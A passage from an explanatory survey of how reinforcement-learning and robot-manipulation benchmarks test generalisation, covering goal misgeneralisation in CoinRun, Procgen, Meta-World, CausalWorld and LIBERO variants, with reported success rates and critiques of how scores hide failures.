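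Moving the coin in 2 percent of levels works because R and R′ give different rewards in those levels. How much variation a policy needs seems to depend on the game. In a maze where the goal was always a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, policies learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random in larger and larger regions around the corner, the policies did better in tests where it could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

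Training can also leave it unclear whether colour or shape defines the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow diagonal line at random places in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 attempts, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether this is an error depends on what the designer wanted, because the goal in training was always both yellow and a line. Training a robot arm on a single red cube creates the same ambiguity.

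To test whether the CoinRun policy was heading for the end wall or something else, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the policy reached the wall, it carried on through. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. It gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and its estimates did not noticeably change when a coin was visible. The policy and its critic had therefore learned two different wrong goals.

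Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the test is low and, on average over its test rollouts τ,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the rollout if the policy is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability under fixed rules that link observations to actions without any goal. The researchers tried the definition on scripted movements in a 20 by 20 grid. A script that kept going to the old goal position had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random when its starting point moved had a 6.7 percent probability. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on experiments like the permeable wall.

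### Seeds and controllable factors

A Procgen seed fully determines a level, but the seed itself doesn't indicate where objects are or how they look. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, the level generators select the artwork and backgrounds and usually place objects uniformly over the valid locations, with occasional game-specific rules. A new seed can therefore change placement and appearance at once, so a drop in a policy's score on new seeds doesn't by itself show which change caused it.

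Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely purely on generation because researchers can vary only the number of training seeds. Such a benchmark measures generalisation overall, so testing one kind of change requires labelling the generated levels or taking the generator apart. In a controllable environment, researchers instead set each factor directly, such as an object's colour or the friction of the floor, and can hold out chosen values or combinations for testing.

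The coin experiment supports their criticism. Every standard CoinRun seed puts the coin at the far right, so the researchers could have tested every seed without finding the fault, and they had to modify the game to reveal it.

There is also a strong case for generating levels. Kirk and colleagues say it is often the only good way to produce very diverse starting states, and Cobbe and colleagues' results show that policies may need thousands of levels before they stop memorising. People could hardly design that many by hand. But generated levels vary only as much as the generator's rules allow. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* found that training on generated levels stopped policies from memorising fixed levels, but that policies could then overfit to the distribution the generator produced.

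Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two. They cite Obstacle Tower, a 3D game that generates its floor layouts but lets the researcher control the visual features. In MiniHack, another of their examples, the researcher can specify a whole level in a description language or leave parts of it to a generator.

*C-Procgen* (2023) applies this idea to Procgen by letting researchers set more than 200 parameters directly, instead of only choosing a seed. The parameters include map size, character speed, reward values and, in one game, the starting size of the fish. A researcher can therefore change one property of a game and keep the others fixed.

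### Later results on these games

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes significant gaps between training and test scores for PPO, a standard RL algorithm, in all 16 Procgen games. Kirk and colleagues list several data augmentation methods that improved both training and test scores on CoinRun or Procgen. They note that most such methods target visual variation, because useful alterations are easiest to produce for images. An improvement on Procgen may therefore come largely from better handling of appearance changes.

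Tests that change a known factor are easier to interpret. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and tested them on levels with a higher difficulty setting. The methods it compared use a world model, a network that learns to predict what the game will show next. The established methods failed to reproduce new enemies from the harder levels in their predicted images, while the paper's own method succeeded. A lower average score on random seeds would not have identified this fault.

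Another line of work changed how policies explore during training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) calls a test situation reachable if the policy could have got into it by acting in the training levels. A cube in a new position is often reachable, because a robot arm could have pushed it there, but a cube of a new colour is not.

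In one study, researchers trained policies from 40 starting situations in a small grid of four rooms and varied how long the policies kept trying random actions. More exploration barely changed the training score, but it improved results from new starting points in familiar rooms, which the policies could have reached during training. It also improved results in rooms with a new layout, which they could not have reached.

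In their later work on Explore-Go, Weltevrede and colleagues explain why exploration might help with unreachable changes such as a new background colour. They trained a policy on four versions of a simple grid, each with its own background colour and starting position. Along the shortest path to the goal, the background colour always predicted the right move, so the policy could learn to respond to the colour. Explore-Go begins each rollout with a random number of purely exploratory steps and trains the policy only on what follows. The policy then has to find the goal from many positions against every background, so colour no longer predicts the right move. On new background colours, PPO generalised with Explore-Go but not without it. The method also improved generalisation on Procgen.

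## What do simulated robot benchmarks for reinforcement learning vary, and what do they hold out?

Langosco and colleagues had to modify CoinRun to test a moved coin, but the program that builds a scene in a robot simulator usually has a separate setting for each object's position, size and colour. The benchmark's designer decides which of these settings change at each reset and which values to keep out of training.

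Some suites hold nothing out. The DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated bodies and simple machines, tests policies in the environment they trained in, as Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) note in *Avalon*. *RMBench* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares seven RL algorithms on nine robot-arm tasks, such as lifting and stacking bricks, with camera images as input. Its main score is the average reward per episode, and it has no separate test scenes.

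Simulated benchmarks that hold anything out mostly hold out appearances. Manipulation benchmarks usually vary positions, but they test policies on the training positions or on new samples from the same range. CausalWorld, a block-building benchmark, is an exception because it can test policies on positions outside the training range.

### Held-out colours, backgrounds and cameras

Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) built *The Distracting Control Suite* from six DeepMind Control tasks, which include swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. They left the physics alone and changed only what the camera shows. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the colour and camera changes:

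- **Colour:** each object's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 1, shift by up to β.
- **Camera:** the camera moves around and above the scene, and rolls, by up to 90β degrees. At β = 1, its distance from the scene ranges from half to two and a half times the original.
- **Background:** frames from as many as 60 real videos replace the plain background.

Each change can stay the same throughout a rollout or vary smoothly during it.

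Stone and colleagues trained policies by RL in undisturbed scenes, then tested them with one kind of change at a time. The best methods lost half their score when object colours shifted by up to 0.6, which is a large change, or when the camera moved by up to 18 degrees. They also lost half when a video was blended only faintly into the original background, with a weight below 0.1.

Including the changes in training hardly helped with colour, but it did help with backgrounds. As the number of training videos increased, scores on those videos fell, while scores on 30 unseen videos rose at first and then levelled off.

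The suite's main benchmark combines all three changes, and policies also train under them. It therefore measures whether a policy can learn despite visual disturbances, not whether it can cope with disturbances absent from training. The easy version uses β = 0.1 and four videos, and the medium version uses β = 0.2 and eight. The best average score out of 1,000 was 836 without disturbances, 343 on the easy version and 170 on the medium one. These 2021 scores are out of date, but two other findings still matter for test design.

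First, the changes did more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. With disturbances that stayed still during each rollout, one method on the easy version kept 88 percent of its score under camera changes, 92 percent under colour changes and 60 percent under new backgrounds. If these effects were independent, the method would have kept

0.88 × 0.92 × 0.60 ≈ 49 percent

of its score under all three. It kept 39 percent. Testing one change at a time can therefore give too hopeful a picture of a scene where several things differ.

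Second, the ranking of methods changed. Policies using two RL algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt, did about equally well in the original scenes, but those using QT-Opt did better under the combined disturbances. Stone and colleagues also turned the camera backwards to measure how much a policy could score without seeing the task. On the medium version with moving disturbances, the tested methods barely beat this baseline.

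*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which has a stricter split. Policies train in one fixed scene and never see the test scenes during training. The test scenes have mild colour changes, strong colour changes, a video replacing only the sky, or a video replacing the entire background. On the walking task, RAD, which randomly crops the training images, scored 636 with mild colour changes, 400 with strong ones, 606 with a video in the sky, and 56 with a video across the whole background.

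Hansen and Wang's own method, SODA, separates visual learning from RL. It trains part of the network to produce the same internal description for an image and for an altered copy, such as one with a random photograph laid over it, while RL uses only the unaltered images. SODA beat the earlier methods in nine of ten comparisons on the strong-colour and sky-video tests. The photograph overlays resemble the video test, which may have helped, but SODA also did well with new colours, which look quite different from the overlays.

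The SODA experiments also included a simulated robot arm that pushes a yellow cube onto a red disc. The policy earns 1 for each step, out of 50, that the cube is on the disc, minus a small penalty for distance. Standard RL scored 14.5 in the training scene, 7.2 with new colours and 0.9 with video backgrounds. SODA scored 21.3, 18.0 and 13.9 in the same three settings. The test scenes also had altered cameras, lighting and textures, so the drop in scores has several possible causes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* reviews later work on the benchmark, which found that strong image augmentation was necessary for good scores.

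Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *RL-ViGen* that researchers had come to treat this benchmark as a gold standard and risked fitting their algorithms to it. Their suite covers walking and similar movement, table-top manipulation, manipulation with a robot hand, driving, and indoor navigation. It varies visual appearance, lighting, camera view, scene structure, and the robot's own body. Each policy trains in a fixed scene and is then tested without further training.

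Yuan and colleagues compared eight algorithms, and none was best in every test. PIE-G, which uses a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, led in indoor navigation and robot-hand tasks. SRM, which alters the fine and coarse detail of training images, led in driving, where rain and darkness change that detail. SGQN, which learns to identify the pixels that matter for a decision, was the only method that kept working under large camera changes. No method performed well when trained on a highway and tested in tunnels, roundabouts and narrow streets, or when a policy trained on one model of robot arm was used to control another.

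A stable score does not necessarily mean that a policy generalises. In the driving tests, an algorithm called DrQ seemed to generalise somewhat to new weather, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that it had collapsed into producing the same distribution of actions whatever the image showed. Like the replayed grasp, such a policy would make no use of vision.

RL-ViGen's five categories do not include object placement. "Scene structure" comes closest, since it includes new maps and extra objects, but Yuan and colleagues mark it as not applicable to table-top and robot-hand manipulation. A policy could therefore do well on every manipulation test in the suite without being tested on reaching objects outside the training positions.

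### Meta-World: many positions, the same ones in the test

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing a puck, opening a drawer and turning a dial. All of them use the same table, arm and action format. The policy receives 39 numbers, including the gripper's position, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, and the goal. It receives no image, so recolouring an object cannot affect what the policy does.

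The positions vary because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a policy could otherwise memorise that anything in one place is a door and anything in another is a drawer. *Task Descriptions*, part of the documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software, lists what moves in each task: the faucet when the task is to turn it, the puck and the goal in pushing, and the nut and the peg in assembly.

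Meta-World has multi-task (MT) and meta-learning (ML) settings. In MT, one policy learns a set of tasks and is scored on those same tasks. In ML, the policy trains on some tasks or positions and then has to adapt quickly to others.

| Setting | Training | Test | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT1 | One task, 50 positions | The same 50 positions | Nothing |
| MT10 and MT50 | 10 or 50 tasks, 50 positions each | The same tasks and positions | Nothing |
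| ML1 | One task, 50 positions | New positions in the same task | Positions |
| ML10 and ML45 | 10 or 45 tasks | Five other tasks, 40 new positions each | Tasks and positions |

For the MT settings, Farama Foundation's *Evaluation* calls for one rollout per training position and states that these positions "are the same ones seen during training". The foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions* says of MT1, "There is no testing of generalization involved in this setting." In principle, a program could score 100 percent by storing one successful movement for each of the 50 positions and looking up the right one from the coordinates it receives.

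Yu and colleagues designed the MT settings to test whether one network can learn many skills, and the settings suit that purpose. But "success over 50 random positions" in such a test does not show that the policy would work at a 51st.

The documentation makes this mistake easier, because *Benchmark Descriptions* says that positions are fixed in MT10 and MT50, which could mean that each task has only one position. The software samples the allowed positions when the user creates the benchmark (Farama Foundation, *Basic Usage*), so "fixed" seems to mean that the list of 50 does not change during a run. Older papers distinguished a "fixed" version of Meta-World from a "conditioned" one. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) says that this distinction does not exist in the current version, though it may have existed before. An old MT10 score may therefore come from a narrower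 test than a new one.

ML1 tests held-out positions, but the number differs between sources. *Benchmark Descriptions* gives 10, *Evaluation* gives 40, and Yu and colleagues gave 50. *Basic Usage* also lists three test tasks for ML10, while the other sources list five.

The ML settings don't test zero-shot transfer either. The software hides the goal by replacing its coordinates with zeros, so the policy has to find it by trial and error. In the suggested procedure, the policy gets 10 practice rollouts at each test goal, followed by three scored rollouts. The practice rollouts apply Irpan and Song's second repair, which is to let the policy infer missing information from its own experience. A low ML1 score could mean that the policy failed to find the goal, or that it found the goal but couldn't carry out the new movement.

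Meta-World also defines success generously. A rollout counts as a success if the object is ever close enough to its target, typically within about 5 cm, even if the arm then knocks it away.

In the 2021 version of their paper, Yu and colleagues report that the best method reached 68.3 percent on MT10 and 38.5 percent on MT50. On ML10, RL² succeeded 86.9 percent of the time on its training tasks and 35.8 percent on the test tasks, a gap of about 51 points. The gap reflects both new positions and entirely new tasks, so it does not show how much the new positions contributed.

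McLean and colleagues found that even comparisons on the training positions were flawed. The developers had replaced the reward functions after the first release, and later papers compared results from the two versions. McLean and colleagues re-ran several methods on MT10 with each version. The table gives success rates in percent for three of them, alongside the numbers that researchers had been comparing.

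| Method | Published score | Re-run with old rewards | Re-run with new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE's published score was almost 17 points higher than Soft Modularization's. Much of that lead came from the rewards, since Soft Modularization's score used the old version and MOORE's used the new one. When both used the new rewards, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead.

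The 2025 revision lets users choose between the two reward versions, adds mid-sized sets of 25 tasks, and allows custom sets. It makes scores comparable again, but its multi-task settings still test policies in the environments they were trained in. McLean and colleagues describe the success of current methods in the ML settings as modest, and note that these methods struggle less with new positions in one task than with new tasks.

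### robosuite, ManiSkill and FurnitureBench: fresh samples from one range

Other manipulation suites draw a new object position at every reset instead of reusing a fixed list, which makes storing one movement per position impractical. ManiSkill's cube-picking task, for example, places the cube at random within a 20 cm square.

robosuite, another simulator for robot arms, uses a much smaller area by default. Its standard cube-lifting task places the cube in a 6 cm square at the centre of the table, at a random angle. The difference matters for the blind replayed grasp, which works when the cube is within a 4 cm square. If we ignore the cube's angle, that policy would succeed in

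(4 × 4) / (6 × 6) = 16 / 36 ≈ 44 percent

of rollouts in robosuite, against 4 percent in ManiSkill. Both benchmarks "randomise the position of the cube", but a policy that never looks at the cube would get nearly half marks on one of them.

FurnitureBench, a furniture-assembly benchmark with a physical set-up and a simulator, lets researchers choose low, medium or high randomness for the starting arrangement of the parts. These levels set how hard the task is but do not by themselves separate training positions from test positions. Researchers could test outside the training range by training at the low level and testing at the high one.

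None of the three benchmarks reserves a region of the table for testing in its standard settings, although this would take little work in a simulator.

### CausalWorld: a reserved range for every variable

Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues (2020) designed *CausalWorld* to separate training conditions from test conditions. A simulated three-fingered robot, the TriFinger, moves blocks on a round stage to fill a goal shape. The tasks range from pushing one block to building towers. Researchers can set each block's position, size, colour and mass, as well as friction, gravity and the shape of the goal. For each variable, the benchmark defines two ranges that do not overlap. Space A is intended for training and space B for tests outside the training range.

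| Variable | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| Block's distance from the centre of the stage | 0 to 11 cm | 11 to 15 cm |
| Block's width | 5.5 to 7.5 cm | 7.5 to 9.5 cm |
| Red, green and blue values of the block | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Block's mass | 15 to 45 g | 45 to 100 g |
| Goal height when picking up a block | 8 to 20 cm | 20 to 25 cm |

The positions in space B form a ring around those in space A, so every test position there lies further out than any training position. A tester can draw all variables from space B at once. Alternatively, the tester can draw only one variable, i, from B and leave the rest in A:

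A₁ × A₂ × … × Bᵢ × Aᵢ₊₁ × …

If the score then falls, variable i is the cause. Kirk and colleagues found that benchmarks which only generate levels from a seed lack this control over single factors.

For each of four tasks, Ahmed and colleagues defined 12 test protocols of 200 rollouts each. They scored each rollout by the share of the goal's volume that the blocks filled at the end. They trained 180 policies with three RL algorithms and three training regimes: the same starting scene every time, random goals from space A, or every variable drawn at random from space A. The policies received exact measurements of the scene instead of camera images.

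In the pushing task, policies trained from a single starting scene still coped when the block started elsewhere in space A. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the policies had already pushed the block to many positions while exploring. The same policies did badly when the goal moved. In Weltevrede and colleagues' terms, the new block positions were reachable during training but the new goals were not. Policies trained with random goals handled new goals well.

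Policies trained with everything randomised learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the policies may have needed more data, or that no single strategy may work for every combination, because the policies could not observe all of the randomised properties. The second explanation would mean that the regime breaks the principle of unchanged optimality.

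These 2020 results are out of date as a measure of RL's ability, but they differ between moved blocks and moved goals, which a single average would have hidden.

CausalWorld has ranges for colour, but its pushing protocols change only the block's pose, mass and size, the goal's pose and the floor's friction. Other researchers seem to have made limited use of the separation between ranges. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) evaluated its method with the 12 protocols. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) reported no known earlier research that used the benchmark explicitly to study transfer learning and training curricula.

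### New colours and shapes for a robot finger

In a larger study, *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used an adapted version of CausalWorld with camera images and a single finger of the TriFinger. They asked whether one can predict which policies will still work in a changed scene.

The researchers first trained 240 autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers (here ten) and then reconstruct the image from them. The training images showed a cube in eight colours. They then froze these networks and used RL to train 11,520 policies to either reach the cube or push it to a goal. Each policy received the ten numbers instead of the image, together with the finger's joint angles and velocities. The policies trained with only four of the eight colours.

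Träuble and colleagues tested the policies with a cube in the four training colours, then in the four colours used to train only the autoencoder, and then in colours used to train neither. They repeated all three tests with a sphere in place of the cube, and finally tested the policies on the physical robot.

The ladder did not include changes in position. In the reaching task, the object started at a random place in the arena during training, and the study did not hold out any region for the simulated tests. Its results therefore concern changes in colour, shape and realism, with the object inside the range of positions used in training.

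Many policies still reached well when tested on a sphere. When the sphere had one of the four training colours, every policy got within 5 cm of it on average. The study also scored progress towards the object, from 0 (no closer than at the start) to 1 (touching the centre of a face of the cube), and the average score in these tests was 0.95. When the sphere's colour was new to both networks, almost 70 percent of policies still got within 5 cm on average.

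Träuble and colleagues chose 50 policies that they expected to do well and tested them on the physical robot with a green and a blue cube, using four positions per policy. The policies had been trained entirely in simulation, without domain randomisation or fine-tuning. About 80 percent of them brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. That figure is for selected policies on a reaching task, which requires less precision than grasping.

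The selection used what Träuble and colleagues call a generalisation score. They trained a small network to predict properties such as the cube's position and rotation from the ten numbers, using images that left out some of the variation. They then measured its errors on images that contained the missing variation, such as new colours or photographs of the real robot. Autoencoders with small errors tended to produce policies that earned more reward under the same kind of change. This link came mainly from how accurately the network predicted the cube's position.

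Several more obvious measures worked less well:

- How accurately the autoencoder reconstructed its images predicted success on colours it had already seen, but not on colours new to it.
- The policy's reward in training followed the same pattern.
- Disentanglement, the degree to which each of the ten numbers captures a single property of the scene, did not help once the researchers accounted for how much information the numbers carried.

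Adding noise to the autoencoder's training images helped, both with new colours in simulation and on the real robot. These measures were generally less strongly linked to success in the pushing task.

The generalisation score is useful because it takes little computation. Training a policy to reach the cube took about 1,000 times as much computation as training the small network, which needs only a few labelled images for its test. However, the score measures whether the system can still find the object after a change, not whether the policy could move to a part of the arena that training never covered.

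### What each suite varies and holds out

Factor World, Colosseum, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus test policies on both moved and altered objects, but most of their results come from imitation learning. The table covers the suites described above. Scores from before 2025 are labelled with their year and are historical.

| Suite | Placement varied | Placement held out | Appearance varied | Appearance held out | Usual reported number |
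|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting Control Suite | Only as in the original tasks | No | Colour, camera, background | In separate experiments, not in the main benchmark | Average return out of 1,000; best 343 on easy, 170 on medium (2021) |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | Only as in the original tasks | No | Colour, background | Yes | Average return in unseen scenes; 692 for SODA on walking with strong colour changes (2020) |
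| RL-ViGen | Not a test category | No | Colour, background, lighting, camera | Yes | Return or success rate in unseen scenes (2023) |
| Meta-World, MT settings | 50 positions per task | No | No | No | Success rate on the training positions; 84.9 percent for Soft Modularization on MT10 (2025) |
| Meta-World, ML settings | Yes | Yes, with practice before the test | No | No | Success rate after practice; 35.8 percent for RL² on ML10 (2021) |
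| robosuite, cube lifting | 6 cm square | No | No | No | Return or success rate on fresh samples |
| ManiSkill, cube picking | 20 cm square | No | No | No | Success rate on fresh samples |
| FurnitureBench | Three levels of randomness | No | Not part of the three levels | No | Success rate or assembly steps completed |
| CausalWorld | Blocks and goals | Yes, a separate range | Colour can vary | A separate range exists, but the pushing protocols do not use it | Share of the goal's volume filled, for each protocol (2020) |
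| Robot finger study by Träuble and colleagues | Random in the arena | No | Colour, shape, real images | Yes | Reward and progress towards the object (2022) |

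## How far do success rates fall when objects are moved or look different?

Researchers measure the drop in success rate directly by changing the scene and running a trained policy again with no further training. Almost all the policies in these studies learned by imitating demonstrations, so the drop might be larger or smaller for policies that learned the same tasks by RL.

### Factor World and Colosseum

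Factor World, a simulated benchmark from 2023, has 19 tasks and 11 factors, which are properties of the scene that a tester can change separately. Its developers tested two policies that use ordinary two-dimensional camera images. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) is a similar but larger benchmark, with 14 factors and 20 tasks from RLBench, a library of simulated robot-arm tasks. Six factors are the colour, texture and size of the object the robot handles and of the object that receives it, such as a wine bottle and its rack. Six more are in the surroundings: the table's colour and texture, the walls, the lighting, the camera's position, and extra objects (distractors). The last two are friction and mass.

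A script produces 100 training demonstrations for each task without varying any of the 14 factors. Each policy then attempts each task 25 times under each factor. With so few attempts, a policy whose true success rate is 50 percent will often score 40 or 60 percent on a single task, so averages over all tasks are more reliable than any one task's score.

Changing one factor cut the success rates of these 2024 policies by 30 to 50 percent, and changing several at once cut them by more than 75 percent. Distractors, the colour of the handled object and the lighting reduced success most. Object size had less effect, but some tasks varied it only slightly. The basketball's size changed by up to 25 percent in either direction, while the size of the object in the hockey task changed by only 5 percent.

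Moving the object is not one of the 14 factors. Objects start in varied positions in every Colosseum rollout and in the training demonstrations. The policies had therefore trained on different object positions but not on different colours or lighting, which probably helps to explain why appearance came out as the main weakness.

Colosseum's leaderboard ranks policies by the percentage change in their success rate. Like any generalisation gap used on its own, this makes a policy that fails everywhere look better than it is.

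### LIBERO and its usual protocol

LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm, came out in 2023 as a test of lifelong learning and has since become the most common benchmark for VLAs. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that each of LIBERO's 130 tasks has 50 human demonstrations, recorded in almost the same layout.

Researchers usually report results on four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the robot picks up a black bowl from different places and puts it on a plate. In Object, it puts different groceries in a basket. In Goal, the scene stays the same while the task changes, for example from opening a drawer to turning on the stove. Long, also called LIBERO-10, has tasks with several steps.

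A developer fine-tunes a policy on demonstrations of these tasks and then tests it on the same tasks. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) used 50 rollouts per task from 50 stored starting states, or 2,000 rollouts in all. The *LeRobot documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used robot-learning library, recommends only 10 per task, or 400 in all, and advises averaging over three random seeds because scores can vary by a few percent.

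The test instructions, objects, surroundings and goals are the training ones. Only the starting positions differ, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe those differences as almost invisible to the eye. They write the condition as

d_TV(p₀, p₀′) ≤ ε, with ε much smaller than 1

p₀ and p₀′ are the distributions of starting states in training and in the test, and d_TV is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The test uses fresh samples from the training range, which is very narrow.

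Zhou and colleagues list 21 models with published LIBERO scores. Eighteen were trained by imitation alone, and three used RL, two of them in addition to imitation. The best average success rates are 97 or 98 percent.

A score can depend heavily on the exact starting layout. When Yang and colleagues ran LIBERO in a newer version of MuJoCo, one task began from a slightly different scene, and the VLA π0 went from 11 successes in 50 rollouts to 37. On tasks whose starting scene did not change, π0 scored 69.7 percent in one version and 70.0 percent in the other.

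### LIBERO-PRO: swapped objects and a score of zero

Zhou and colleagues varied LIBERO's tasks one aspect at a time, changing the object's appearance or size, the starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. A changed task has a new target or action, such as "pick up the bowl" instead of "pick up the bottle", but uses only objects and actions that appear in training.

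The tests covered three VLAs trained by imitation, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 rollouts per task. The table gives their success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites.

| Test | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| New object appearance or size | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Moved objects | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Reworded instruction | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Changed task | 0 | 0 | 1 |
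| New surroundings | 68 | 39 | 53 |

New colours and reworded instructions barely lowered these models' success rates, but two of the models failed completely when objects were moved. The effect of new surroundings varied by suite. OpenVLA kept a 98 percent success rate in the Goal suite but scored zero on every task in the Object suite.

π0.5's 21 percent on moved objects also hides a split. In the Goal suite it averaged 38 percent, but no task came out near 38. It succeeded in 88 to 98 percent of rollouts on four tasks, including putting the cream cheese in the bowl, and in none on the other six.

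Zhou and colleagues also moved objects by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 units, while π0.5 still had some success up to 0.4 units before it also fell to zero. If these are MuJoCo's usual metres, 0.2 units is 20 cm, the full width of the square in which ManiSkill places its cube. A 20 cm move is a fair test of whether a policy looks for the object, but a policy that fails it may still cope with much smaller moves.

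### How the overall score hides the failure

LIBERO-PRO's leaderboard sums up each model by its mean over all the tests. For OpenVLA, the five changed conditions in the table average

(0.93 + 0 + 0.97 + 0 + 0.68) / 5 ≈ 0.52

OpenVLA solved none of the moved-object tests and none of the changed-task tests, although this number alone might suggest that it copes with about half of all changes. Singh and Kanjilal point out that a model that repeats its training movements, like the blind replayed grasp, can still score highly when only the object's appearance or the wording changes.

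The overall score is also a poor way to rank models. π0.5 scores 0.53, only 0.01 above OpenVLA, although it is the only one of the three models with substantial success on moved objects. OpenVLA comes close overall because it does better in the tests with new surroundings. When only the moved-object and changed-task tests are averaged, π0.5 scores 0.11 and OpenVLA scores 0.

### Which instruction did the policy receive?

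The changed-task scores are disputed. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the benchmark's code gives the policy the old instruction but checks whether it has completed the new task. If so, a policy that did exactly as instructed would score zero.

Singh and Kanjilal gave their policy the instruction stored with the new task, and they say that the leaderboard's changed-task scores depend on which instruction the policy is given. On changed tasks, π0.5 averages 0.01 on the leaderboard but 0.26 in an independent re-evaluation that used the new instruction. If its other scores stayed the same, the higher score would raise its total from 0.53 to 0.58.

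The zero scores on changed tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot follow a new instruction. The moved-object results are more reliable, because swapping two objects does not change the instruction. After Chen and colleagues corrected the instructions, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, another imitation-trained VLA, both still scored at least 42 points lower on swapped objects and on changed tasks than on the original tasks.

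### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, also started from LIBERO but chose different changes:

- **Camera:** the fixed camera's position, angle or field of view.
- **Robot:** the arm's pose at the start of the rollout.
- **Layout:** extra objects, a displaced target, or both.
- **Language:** longer or more indirect instructions.
- **Light, background and noise:** illumination, surface textures, and blur or similar distortions of the image.

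The benchmark contains 10,030 changed versions of the tasks. *ELMO* (2026) describes a protocol that runs each version once and pools all the results into an overall score. Categories with more versions count for more, so the overall score differs from the average of the seven category scores. *ELMO* also warns that the instruction field can contain leftover text from file names, such as a camera identifier, which testers need to remove.

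Fei and colleagues tested ten models. Four belong to the OpenVLA family, so that family strongly affects the averages. One model, RIPT-VLA, was fine-tuned with RL, and it scored within three points of the imitation-trained OpenVLA-OFT in every category. The table gives the average drop in success rate across the ten models, in percentage points, and the success rates of π0 in the same study. The last column gives later scores for π0.5, reported in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) but taken from another group's paper.

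| Change | Average loss, ten models | π0, success in percent | π0.5, success in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.2 | 96.9 |
| Camera | 62 | 15.8 | 72.0 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 6.6 | 76.6 |
| Image noise | 40 | 79.4 | 86.7 |
| Layout | 30 | 70.4 | 86.0 |
| Light | 30 | 79.6 | 96.1 |
| Language | 25 | 61.0 | 86.5 |
| Background | 23 | 78.5 | 95.2 |

Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose lowered success rates about twice as much as changing the layout. The camera results depended heavily on whether the policy also had a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the gripper and keeps the same view of it. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, succeeded 59.7 percent of the time when the fixed camera was moved, compared with 16.8 percent for a version without one.

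The wrist camera also helps explain why many models tolerated new lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out both cameras, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the fixed camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of rollouts. The models whose success fell most under new lighting, such as OpenVLA and Nora, use only the fixed camera.

Newer imitation-trained policies lose much less. Besides π0.5, these include the model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which succeeded 69.7 percent of the time with a moved camera, 66.0 percent with a new starting pose and 82.1 percent with a new layout. It predicts each movement in its own coordinate frame, which turns with the task, instead of in one fixed to the room.

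### Why the two benchmarks disagree about placement

Moved objects were the worst scene change in LIBERO-PRO, where π0 scored zero, but only a middling one in LIBERO-Plus, where π0 kept 70.4 percent. π0 had almost the same score on the original tasks in both studies, 92 and 94 percent, so the difference must come mostly from the tests. (OpenVLA is harder to compare. It scored 97 percent on the original tasks in one study and 76.5 in the other, so the two groups evidently did not run the same version in the same way.)

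LIBERO-PRO never moves the camera or changes the arm's starting pose, so its results cannot show whether moving an object lowers success rates more than moving the camera does.

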